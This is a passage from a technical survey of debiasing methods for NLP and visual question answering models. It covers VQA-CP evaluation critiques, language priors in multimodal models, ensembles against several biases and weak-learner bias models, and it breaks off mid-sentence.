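"Don't Take the Easy Way Out" introduces TriviaQA-CP, a dataset built from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with passages that contain the answers. In one version, the training set has no questions about locations and the test set has only questions about locations. A second version does the same with questions about people. A model trained without location questions can learn that place names are never the answer. The bias-only model sees only the output of a program that tags words in the passage as people, places or organizations.

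On location questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 41.2% with ordinary training to 44.4% with a product of experts and 47.8% with the learned-mixin +H. On questions about people, the learned-mixin +H raised it from 39.7% to 44.4%. Scores on questions like those in training fell by 1.5 points in the location experiment and 0.4 in the people experiment, the smallest losses in the three datasets. Clark and colleagues suspect the gain for people was smaller because the main model has trouble telling people from organizations and groups, and so never learned a strong bias against answers that name people.

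### Settings chosen on the test set

As with the planted cues, Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy penalty by comparing scores on the test sets. The best value was 0.36 for VQA-CP, 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD, and 0.4 and 0.2 for the two versions of TriviaQA-CP. Earlier work on VQA-CP had also tuned on the test set.

The Adversarial SQuAD results allow an estimate of how much this knowledge helped. The best score is 9.3 points above ordinary training. The product of experts, which has no penalty to tune, gains 4.6 points with the filtered bias-only model and 1.9 points without the filter. The 1.9-point gain is the closest to what someone could expect if they knew about the shortcut but had never seen the distractors.

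VQA-CP does not allow the same comparison, because no version of the experiment uses a less exact description of the bias. The learned-mixin gained 9.5 points there without a tuned penalty, but its bias-only model uses the same 65 question types that Agrawal and colleagues used to divide the data.

In their 2020 follow-up, Clark and colleagues reduced the problem by using one setting for all their datasets. They still needed examples with the changed bias to choose that setting, but argued that one that works on such different tasks will probably work on new ones. They also pointed out that any challenge set covers only the biases its creators thought of. Other biases may remain in the test data, and a model that correctly ignores them will score lower.

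### What a high score on VQA-CP means

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argue that three practices made VQA-CP scores misleading. Most methods relied, deliberately or not, on how Agrawal and colleagues divided the data. Many researchers chose their settings on the test set, since the dataset has no validation set. They also measured in-distribution accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2.

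The first habit matters because the answers in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in the training set. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usually right in the test. A model can therefore score well without looking at the photograph, by avoiding the answers it saw most often in training.

To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues tested several methods that are useless in practice. One picks answers at random, in proportion to how often each occurred in training for that question type. An inverted version picks rare answers more often than common ones. A third runs an ordinary UpDn model and always discards its top answer.

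They also tried a more serious method, which trains the model on a second copy of the questions, each paired with the wrong photograph. An added penalty, with strength λ, lowers the probability of the original answer in these mismatched pairs. The table compares these methods with published results. The second column shows accuracy on 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training set, using the same trained model as the other columns.

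| Method | Held-out training data | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (UpDn) | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Random answers | 37.6% | 10.4% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| First choice rejected | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| Wrong photographs, λ = 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% |
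| Wrong photographs, λ = 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| RUBi | not reported | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% |
| Learned-mixin | not reported | 48.8% | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% |
| Learned-mixin +H | not reported | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% |

Inverted guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. The learned-mixin's gain comes almost entirely from yes/no questions, where it improved by about 30 points, compared with less than 2 on the "other" questions. Inverting answers and using the photographs would both raise the yes/no score, so the score alone is not enough to tell which the learned-mixin is doing.

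Retraining hides how much accuracy the wrong-photograph method loses. At λ = 12, accuracy on the held-out training data was 10.5 points lower than with ordinary training. When the researchers retrained the model on VQA v2, as was customary, the loss appeared to be only 2.7 points. Common and rare answers are more evenly balanced in VQA v2, so a method that works against common answers has less effect there.

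Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan reached a similar conclusion about a different family of methods in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). HINT and SCR use human annotations of the important parts of each photograph, and train the model to base its answers on those parts. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with annotations that pointed to the wrong parts, and again with random ones.

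| Training | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant parts | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random parts, new in each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The same model scored 40.1% without either method. The kind of annotation made no difference, so the gain cannot come from looking at the right part of the photograph. Shrestha and colleagues propose that both methods work by disrupting what the model has learned about usual answers, and note that accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to about 75%. To test this, they added a loss that pushes the model's scores for all answers towards zero, whether or not the model answered correctly. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

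The study that proposed the crude penalty did not test ensembles with a bias-only model. But the penalty scored slightly higher than the learned-mixin without using any information about question types. An improvement of 9 points on VQA-CP is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a particular bias.

### Shortcuts that combine words and objects

*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) tested the same methods on the shortcuts that occur naturally in VQA v2. An algorithm searched the training set for combinations of question words and detected objects that often go with one answer, so the researchers didn't have to name a bias themselves. It found 1.12 million such rules, about 90% of which combine words with objects. One rule gives the answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. This rule is right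 98% of the time in training, but it is wrong when the photograph contains a racket and the question is about a soccer field in the background.

The researchers then collected the 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. They trained UpDn with each method on ordinary VQA v2, so the usual answers were the same in training and testing.

| Training method | All VQA v2 questions | Natural counterexamples | VQA-CP v2 |
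|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.5% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| RUBi | 61.9% | 32.3% | 44.2% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 61.2% | 34.3% | 52.1% |
| Wrong photographs | 63.3% | 34.4% | 55.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.6% | 34.3% | 39.5% |

The learned-mixin +H, which gained more than 12 points on VQA-CP, gained only 0.35 points on the natural counterexamples and lost 2.4 points overall. RUBi did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Dancette and colleagues suggest that the methods exploit the reversed answers in VQA-CP, which VQA v2 doesn't have. The bias-only models were also a poor match for these shortcuts, because a model given only the question can't detect a racket in the image and so can't discourage the main model from linking rackets to tennis. Learning from Failure, which doesn't require anyone to name the bias, gained as much on the counterexamples as the learned-mixin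 +H without lowering overall accuracy, but a gain this small has little practical value.

### Replies to the criticism

Teney and colleagues do not recommend abandoning VQA-CP, but they advise researchers to evaluate a single trained model on both held-out training data and the test set, and to concentrate on the "other" questions, where random guessing fails. Some improvement remains by this standard. When they trained and tested the wrong-photograph method on these questions alone, test accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.0%, while accuracy on the held-out training data fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. In the published results, the learned-mixin +H also scores 3 points higher than ordinary training on these questions, although its penalty was tuned for the test.

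In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) defend the use of human annotations. They trained models to answer correctly from the important parts of a photograph alone, to be uncertain when shown only the unimportant parts, and to ignore changes in those parts. They also trained the models' measured sensitivity to each part to match the annotations. This improved accuracy both in-distribution and on data with changed priors. Unlike the improvements from HINT and SCR, this one disappeared when the annotations were random.

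In *VisFIS*, Ying and colleagues also measured whether models gave the right answers for the right reasons, for example by hiding the unimportant parts of the photograph. These measures predicted accuracy on data with changed priors no better than in-distribution accuracy did, so there is no good substitute for testing on such data.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues instead that the data are at fault. Object detectors often miss or mislabel the object a question is about, in which case no model can base its answer on that object. Such examples weaken training and dilute the test results, so the methods could help more than they appear to. Both replies concern methods that learn from annotated photographs, and neither shows that a question-only bias model makes the main model use the image.

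### Language priors in multimodal models

Recent multimodal models, which combine a large language model with an image encoder, still sometimes answer from the text alone. Researchers now describe this as reliance on a language prior. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment on twelve VQA benchmarks in which a large share of three models' answers stayed the same when the images were heavily blurred or completely obscured.

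These models often recognize the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on filling in a missing word in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the photograph the women play soccer and the men play volleyball, but the text alone suggests "volleyball". For cases where a model's text-only answer was wrong, the researchers asked it simpler questions about the photograph. The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B answered these questions correctly, depending on whether it had kept or corrected its text-only answer after seeing the photograph.

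| Question about the photograph | Kept the wrong answer | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 92.9% | 98.7% |
| Are the women playing soccer? | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | 16.1% | 59.8% |

The model usually recognized the soccer game in both cases, but its ability to reject the misleading alternative differed greatly. Three other models showed the same pattern.

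Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested 24 models on 4,500 images of rare but real situations, such as a square watermelon. They first asked each question without the image, then counted how often a model repeated a wrong answer after seeing the image. GPT-5.5 did so on 26.0% of the questions it had first got wrong, Gemini 3 Flash on 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30.4%. The overall figures improve clearly with model size, although the researchers conclude that larger models do not solve the problem. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion, and in Qwen2.5-VL from 63.2% at 3 billion to 37.0% at 72 billion.

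Both groups run the model itself without the image, instead of using a separate question-only model, so they measure that model's own priors. Ma and colleagues found that two models' text-only answers agree less than 80% of the time, so a bias-only model built for one would fit another imperfectly. People still have to decide in advance that the text is the source of the bias, but they no longer have to list the question types or the usual answers.

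Several current methods subtract these text-driven predictions from the model's output, much as a product of experts makes the main model account for what the bias-only model does not explain. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, two methods that subtract the predictions while the model answers lowered the rate of repeated wrong answers from 42.7% to about 39%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 47.7%. Training had a larger effect but sometimes did harm.

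| Training method | Repeated wrong answers | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a visual reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 55.9% |
| Post-hoc, which penalises answers that are likely with an empty image | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| NaPO, which trains the model to prefer answers based on the image | 37.1% | 49.5% |
| MAPS | 35.1% | 56.8% |

The Post-hoc method is the closest to a bias-only model, and it has the same weakness as the bag-of-words model on SNLI. A model's predictions without an image reflect much correct knowledge as well as bias, and penalising all of it lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 14 points.

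Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, try to isolate the misleading part of the input automatically. They detect sarcasm and sentiment in posts with images, where a word such as "weather" or an object such as a mug can become a cue for sarcasm. A multimodal model masks the words and image regions that carry the main meaning, and what remains is treated as the suspected bias. One version of the method subtracts the predictions made from these remains, using weights tuned on validation data. Another uses a router to select, for each example, whether to correct for the text, the image, both or neither, similar to the role of *g* in the learned-mixin. Nobody has to name the cue, but the method assumes that the masking model can distinguish the main meaning from the context. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes gets this wrong, and they use the router to reduce the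 effect of these mistakes.

MAPS, Ma and colleagues' own method, again uses explicit descriptions, but a language model writes them. Claude Opus 4.7 listed common expectations, such as that water flows downwards, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each. The researchers kept the expectations for which Qwen3-VL-8B gave one option a probability above 0.90. Claude then wrote 20 true sentences about exceptions to each one, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these sentences. They kept this text separate from the test questions, but compared probability thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to report the results.

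## Several biases in one dataset

The experiments so far mostly targeted one shortcut at a time, but a dataset can contain several. MNLI has at least two well-documented ones: words in the hypothesis that hint at the label, such as "never", and word overlap between the two sentences. Researchers can debias a model against one and measure how much it still relies on the other, which directly tests how debiasing affects a bias it didn't target.

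### Debiasing against one bias or both

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran this test with BERT. They measured reliance on telltale words with a "hard" subset of MNLI, the examples that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier gets wrong, and reliance on overlap with HANS. One bias-only model took only the hypothesis as input, and the other used overlap and similarity features. Changes from ordinary training are in parentheses.

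| Bias-only models | Method | MNLI mismatched | Hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis only | Product of experts | 84.9% | 79.2% (+1.7) | 60.4% (−1.5) |
| Hypothesis only | Debiased focal loss | 84.9% | 78.9% (+1.4) | 60.6% (−1.2) |
| Overlap | Product of experts | 84.6% | 77.9% (+0.4) | 66.3% (+4.4) |
| Overlap | Debiased focal loss | 84.3% | 77.7% (+0.1) | 69.3% (+7.4) |
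| Both | Product of experts | 84.4% | 78.6% (+1.1) | 68.0% (+6.2) |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 84.5% | 78.4% (+0.8) | 69.1% (+7.2) |

Each bias-only model helped almost exclusively on the test for its own bias. Hypothesis-only debiasing lowered the HANS score by 1.5 points, less than the standard deviation of ordinary BERT there (1.9 points over four runs), so the result is better evidence of no effect on overlap bias than of harm. Ordinary MNLI accuracy barely changed in any row and would not have shown which bias remained.

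On SNLI, hypothesis-only debiasing with a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the hard subset from 80.5% to 82.2% and lowered its accuracy on the whole test set by 0.4 points. InferSent, an older recurrent network, had a larger gain and a larger loss, rising from 68.9% to 73.7% on the hard subset and falling from 84.2% to 80.4% overall. These tests closely match the bias-only model, because the hard subset is selected using a classifier with the same restricted input.

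### The joint product of experts

To handle *K* biases at once, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add the log probabilities of all the bias-only models to those of the main model:

*p̂ = softmax(log p + log b₁ + … + log b_K)*.

They train a separate bias-only model for each bias because a single classifier on all the features together could learn relations between the biases. For the joint debiased focal loss, they average the bias-only models' outputs and compute one weight from the average.

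Each added bias-only model removes some training signal. The table shows how strongly training pushes up the correct label's logit before the main model has learned anything, when each bias-only model gives one label a probability of 0.80 and the other two 0.10 each.

| Bias-only models | Combined probability of the correct label | Push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One, right | 0.80 | 0.20 |
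| Two, both right | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Two, one right and one wrong | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two, both wrong in the same way | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Examples that both bias-only models get right contribute almost nothing to training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected a slight loss in performance because the remaining examples have to serve both purposes. The joint model scored only 0.6 points lower on the hard subset than the model debiased against hypothesis cues alone, and it scored 1.7 points higher on HANS than the model debiased against overlap alone.

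The joint formula also assumes more than the single-bias formula, because the biases must be independent of each other among examples with the same label. Suppose both bias-only models detect the same cue, which is right 80% of the time. Their product gives the indicated label a probability of 0.97. To minimise the loss, the main model learns to treat the cue as evidence against that label, giving it 0.06 instead of the neutral 0.33 when the rest of the input offers no clue. Hypothesis words and overlap are partly dependent, because adding "not" to a hypothesis usually lowers its overlap with the premise.

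### The conflicting result from DRiFt

He and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model did help on HANS. They report F1 scores for each label, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report overall accuracy, but this difference does not explain the conflicting results. Half the pairs in each part of HANS are entailed, so accuracy can be calculated from the two F1 scores. Averaged over the three parts, accuracy is about 52% for ordinary BERT, 67% after hypothesis-only debiasing and 69% after debiasing with the hand-made features.

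The starting point of 52% is unusually low, since other groups measured 61% to 64% for ordinary BERT. Judging from the F1 scores, He and colleagues' ordinary BERT got about 4% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, and the debiased one got 69%. McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary training runs ranged from 5% to 55% on those pairs. An unlucky baseline run could therefore account for much of the gain, though none of those 100 runs reached 69%.

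The training set-ups also differed. DRiFt used a full BERT as its bias-only model and trained the main model for eight passes through the data, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a shallow classifier and three passes. The stronger bias-only model probably doesn't explain the difference in results. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) used RoBERTa as the hypothesis-only model in a product of experts, and accuracy on HANS stayed at 63.8%. Longer training is still a plausible cause, but neither group tested its effect separately, so the DRiFt result is weak evidence that removing one bias removes another.

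### Three biases at once

The same 2020 study then combined three bias-only models: Clark and colleagues' overlap model, the RoBERTa hypothesis-only model, and a classifier that used only the lengths of the two sentences. All the main models were BERT trained on MNLI. "Surface patterns" in the table refers to MNLI examples in which a telltale pattern points to the wrong label.

| Training | MNLI | Hard SNLI | Surface patterns | HANS |
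|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 72.2% | 73.9% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts, overlap | 82.8% | 71.4% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Product of experts, hypothesis only | 83.3% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts, length | 80.9% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Product of experts, all three | 81.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting, all three weights multiplied | 84.0% | 71.9% | 71.7% | 54.6% |
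| Three separately reweighted models, combined | 84.5% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 72.5% |

The joint product of experts lost the whole gain on HANS and did worse than ordinary training in every column. This contradicts the good joint result with two biases. The length model is a likely cause, because it lowered HANS accuracy even by itself. The three models also share information, so the product counts some clues more than once. RoBERTa can detect the hypothesis's length, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise cannot overlap with it completely.

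Multiplying the weights did even worse on HANS. If all three bias-only models give the correct label a probability of 0.80, the example gets a weight of 0.008. If they all give it 0.10, the weight is 0.73, about 90 times as large, so a few examples dominate training.

Training a separate reweighted model for each bias and combining the three at test time worked best, but it triples the compute needed for each prediction. The researchers did not compare this with an ensemble of three ordinary models, so it is unclear how much of the 8.7-point gain on HANS comes from debiasing and how much from combining models. More varied data also helped, without anyone having to identify a bias. Training RoBERTa on four NLI datasets instead of MNLI alone raised its HANS accuracy from 72.0% to 77.0%.

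### Why removing one shortcut can hurt

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found the problem in image datasets, where mitigating one shortcut made models rely more on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives when this happens for a linear classifier with two labels. A feature that points to the correct label with probability *r* in training adds log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the score if it points to the correct label on a given example, and subtracts it if it doesn't. The classifier is right when the total is above zero. Debiasing against a shortcut sets that shortcut's contribution to zero.

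Suppose the genuine evidence is right 85% of the time, shortcut A 80% and shortcut B 90%. Their contributions are 1.73, 1.39 and 2.20. The table gives the totals on examples where the genuine evidence is right.

| Example | No debiasing | Debiased against A | Debiased against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 |
| A wrong, B right | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 |
| Both wrong | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 |

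Removing A turns the first row from right to wrong, because A had been helping to outweigh B. The worst total still improves, from −1.85 to −0.46, and Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as the list of covered shortcuts grows. The list doesn't have to be complete. Covering B alone makes every row right, because the genuine evidence outweighs A, so the strongest shortcuts are the most important to cover.

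Alavi's classifier learns from inputs edited to make the shortcut random, and it uses no bias-only model. In this simple setting, though, a product of experts with a calibrated bias-only model would subtract the same term and get the same totals. Image networks trained with several planted shortcuts followed the predicted pattern. A model's score on one challenge set can therefore fall while its worst-case performance improves, and only a test that combines the biases will show the improvement. Combinations are also harder for methods without a bias-only model. *MiMu* (2025), which works on individual pixels and words, did less well against several shortcuts than against one, possibly because a single word can carry more than one shortcut.

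### Fact-checking from the claim alone

The claims in FEVER contain cues to their labels, a bias much like the hypothesis cues in NLI. The labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa got 61.5% right from the claim alone and 88.9% from the claim and evidence together. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues built a challenge set, FEVER Symmetric, by adding new claims and evidence. Each claim appears with evidence that supports it and evidence that refutes it, so judging by the claim alone is no better than guessing.

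Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with a claim-only model in a product of experts, which raised its accuracy on the symmetric FEVER set from 56.5% to 66.3% and on ordinary FEVER examples from 86.0% to 86.5%. Debiased focal loss reached 64.0% on the symmetric set. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) later reimplemented the method in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* and found a smaller gain, from 56.0% to 61.9%, averaged over five runs.

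Scores from different papers are often not comparable because there are two versions of the test. The newer one has additional cases, with 708 pairs for choosing settings and 712 for testing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, found that ordinary BERT scored 58.3% on the first version and 65.3% on the second. The second score is almost as high as that of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased model, whose 56.5% baseline suggests it was tested on the first version. Utama and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting scores on both versions.

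### Choosing a bias-only model for each bias

Most work uses the same small classifier for every bias. For each bias, Zhao and colleagues instead tried bias-only models of several sizes, from logistic regression to a full-sized BERT, trained only on examples that show that bias. They kept the one that produced the best main model on counterexamples to the bias. They took these counterexamples from the ordinary evaluation data, so they could choose without HANS or FEVER Symmetric, but they still needed a description of each bias.

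| Bias | Best bias-only model | Counterexamples, ordinary BERT | Counterexamples, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (FEVER) | BERT-base | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| Evidence only (FEVER) | BERT-tiny | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| All hypothesis words in the premise (MNLI) | BERT-tiny | 28.6% | 45.3% |
| Hypothesis is a run of words from the premise (MNLI) | BERT-mini | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Negation word in the hypothesis (MNLI) | Logistic regression | 77.2% | 77.7% |

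The wrong bias-only model can reduce accuracy on the counterexamples, which fell to 60.8% when BERT-base was the bias-only model for negation. A model of that size probably learned part of the task along with the bias, as the bag-of-words model did on SNLI.

Combining the selected models raised HANS accuracy from 63.1% to 70.6% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.8% to 81.5%. In the same comparison, confidence regularization, which softens a teacher model's predictions on biased examples, reached 70.5% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI. The combination reached 69.1% on the first version of FEVER Symmetric and 73.5% on the second. It also raised accuracy on ordinary FEVER examples from 86.1% to 93.3%. Bias ensembles usually lose accuracy on such data, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain the increase, so these results need replication.

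The selected biases may also conflict. Debiasing BERT against negation alone lowered its HANS score from 63.1% to 59.9%, even though HANS contains no negated hypotheses. The drop may be chance, since ordinary BERT's standard deviation was 3.1 points, but Zhao and colleagues saw a possible conflict between biases and left it as an open problem. Someone who does not know which biases future data will contain cannot tell which bias-only models to leave out.

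### Transfer to twelve other datasets

Different datasets share SNLI's biases to different degrees, so the right amount of debiasing varies. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets, including science questions, pairs of Quora questions and both parts of MNLI. They added a setting α to the product of experts to control how strongly the bias-only model counts.

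The product of experts beat ordinary training on ten of the twelve datasets, by 0.2 to 3.8 points and by 1.1 on average. Debiased focal loss gained an average of 1.2 points on the same ten. Neither method improved accuracy on MNLI, whose biases resemble SNLI's.

But the researchers chose the debiasing strength separately for each target, from seven values. They used labelled development data from that target or, for MNLI and one diagnostic set, from a closely related one. Ordinary training had no such setting to adjust. Part of a one-point gain could come from this choice alone, and the experiment does not show what a single strength fixed in advance would achieve. The results apply to someone who has some labelled examples of the new task, which is a much easier position than knowing only the training data.

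### Five biases in one example

Large language models still have trouble when several simple biases push them toward the same answer. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) built NLI examples with up to five features that make models favour entailment: high word overlap, similar meaning, a short hypothesis, a speculative word such as "might", and a man in a mostly male occupation. Reward models can also favour several irrelevant features of a response at once.

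| Model, with extended reasoning | Three biases | Five biases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.3% | 63.4% |

In tests by Sun and colleagues, debiasing methods that recalibrate a model's answers or change its prompt helped, but scores on five biases stayed low. When the models used no extended reasoning or worked examples, the best method for each model raised Qwen3-235B's score from 53.2% to 54.8%, Gemma 3 27B's from 46.7% to 52.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 34.2% to 41.9%. The tests did not include a bias ensemble.

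The low scores partly reflect a debatable label. In the neutral examples, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, and the hypothesis describes what "he" might do. The label is neutral only because the premise doesn't state Alex's gender, and many readers would take "he" to mean Alex. These examples make up a third of the test, so a model that got only these wrong would score 67%. But the pronoun does not explain the models' errors on contradictions, which were more common than their errors on entailments.

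### What debiased models still represent

A challenge set measures only a model's answers, but a model can stop acting on a bias and still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov looked for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from a trained model's internal representation of it. They froze each BERT model and trained a linear probe on the vector that feeds its final classification layer. The probe predicted whether a premise-hypothesis pair shows a given bias, for example whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Half of the examples had the property, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

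Probe accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe with enough data may succeed even when the property is hard to extract. The researchers therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns. It trains on 2% of the examples and predicts the next portion, then trains on all of those and predicts the portion after that, until it has covered the dataset. Each prediction costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave the true answer. A probe that knows nothing pays 1 bit per example, and the compression score is this baseline cost divided by the actual cost:

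*C = L_uniform / L_online*.

A score of 1 means the probe extracted nothing, and a score of 4 means it needed only a quarter of a bit per example. The table compares BERT before fine-tuning, after ordinary training, and after end-to-end training with a product of experts and a bias-only model for the known biases. The challenge set is the relevant non-entailed part of HANS for the overlap biases, the hard subset for negation in NLI, and FEVER Symmetric for FEVER.

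| Probed bias and training data | *C*, before fine-tuning | *C*, ordinary | *C*, debiased | Challenge set, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 38.9% → 65.3% |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.5% → 17.4% |
| Lexical overlap, SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 48.4% → 65.0% |
| Negation, SNLI | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 80.5% → 82.4% |
| Negation, MNLI | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 76.7% → 77.4% |
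| Negation, FEVER | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 56.0% → 61.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning already makes the biases easier to extract, and debiasing usually makes them easier still. The effect is clear for negation in SNLI and negligible in FEVER. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4 made overlap easier to extract from models trained on MNLI. The extractability of nine general linguistic properties, such as tense, changed little, so debiasing did not make all information easier to extract.

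Debiasing methods that produced larger gains on the challenge set also tended to increase compression more. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 for negation in MNLI. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models. One exception to the trend was confidence regularization on SNLI, which lowered the compression score for lexical overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but raised accuracy on the HANS pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%.

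The probe measures what a new classifier could extract from the representation. The model's own final layer may not use that information, or may use it differently, so these results do not mean that the debiased models act on the bias more than before. For negation in MNLI, confidence regularization raised the compression score from 2.4 to 2.9 while accuracy on the hard subset stayed the same. Some of the information is also useful, since a model has to detect "not" to understand a sentence. Overcompensation is another possible explanation, which Mendelson and Belinkov did not test. A main model that has learned to count a cue against its usual label must still detect the cue.

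The finding matters most when a developer reuses a debiased encoder, because a new final layer trained on data with the same bias can easily pick up the shortcut. To remove the bias from the representation itself, *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) trains the sentence encoder against 20 classifiers that try to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis alone. This improved accuracy on the hard SNLI subset. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported that an earlier adversarial method scored 66.3% on that subset, 2.6 points below ordinary training. They suggest that such methods also remove hypothesis information that the task needs.

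## Replacing the expert with a weak model

Most of the bias-only models described so far depended on someone who had studied the dataset and knew which biases to look for. Two papers from 2020 object that this analysis is slow and finds only some of the biases. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, point out that every new dataset needs its own analysis. Sanh and colleagues add that the analysis may require private details of how the annotators worked.

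Both groups kept the bias ensemble but replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a weak learner, a small or briefly trained model that receives the whole input. They didn't specify which cue it should use, but expected it to learn the shortcuts because it had too few parameters or was trained on too few examples to learn much else.

### A briefly trained copy of the main model

Utama and colleagues first examined how BERT learns a planted shortcut. They put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The digit stood for the correct label in a chosen share of those pairs, from 60% to 90%, and for a wrong label in the rest. During training, they measured accuracy on test pairs where every digit was right and on the same pairs with every digit wrong.

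Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% with correct digits and fell to almost 0% with incorrect ones, so it was relying almost entirely on the digit. It later learned to use the sentences too, but it still relied partly on the digit at the end of training.

| Digits that were right in training | Ordinary test set | All digits right | All digits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
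| 90% | 83.6% | 97.1% | 61.7% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 70.4% |
| 70% | 83.9% | 92.8% | 75.5% |
| 60% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

A copy of BERT whose training is stopped early might therefore serve as a bias-only model, but its predictions have low confidence. After one pass through 5,000 examples, it gave most of the labels it chose a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing.

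An unsure bias-only model hardly changes the training of the main model. Suppose it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. In a product of experts with an untrained main model, the gradient on the correct logit then has a size of 0.60 when the bias-only model is right and 0.70 when it is wrong. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, the sizes are 0.05 and 0.975, so the examples that the bias-only model gets wrong dominate training.

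Utama and colleagues therefore made the weak learner overconfident by training it for several passes on a smaller random sample. For MNLI, they used three passes through 2,000 examples. The weak learner then made predictions for the training examples it had not seen.

This overconfidence conflicts with the earlier finding that a bias-only model should be calibrated. Utama and colleagues selected weak learners that were right on 60% to 70% of the unseen examples but made more than 90% of their predictions with a confidence above 0.9. Suppose a weak learner is right 65% of the time and always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95. By Xiong and colleagues' formula, a main model with no other evidence would learn to disfavor that label, giving it a probability of about 0.05 instead of a neutral one third.

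### Annealing

A weak learner may detect several biases at once, so it discounts more examples than a model built for one bias. To recover some of that training signal, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the weak learner's probabilities, a procedure they call annealing. At step *t* of *T*, they replace each probability *b_j* with

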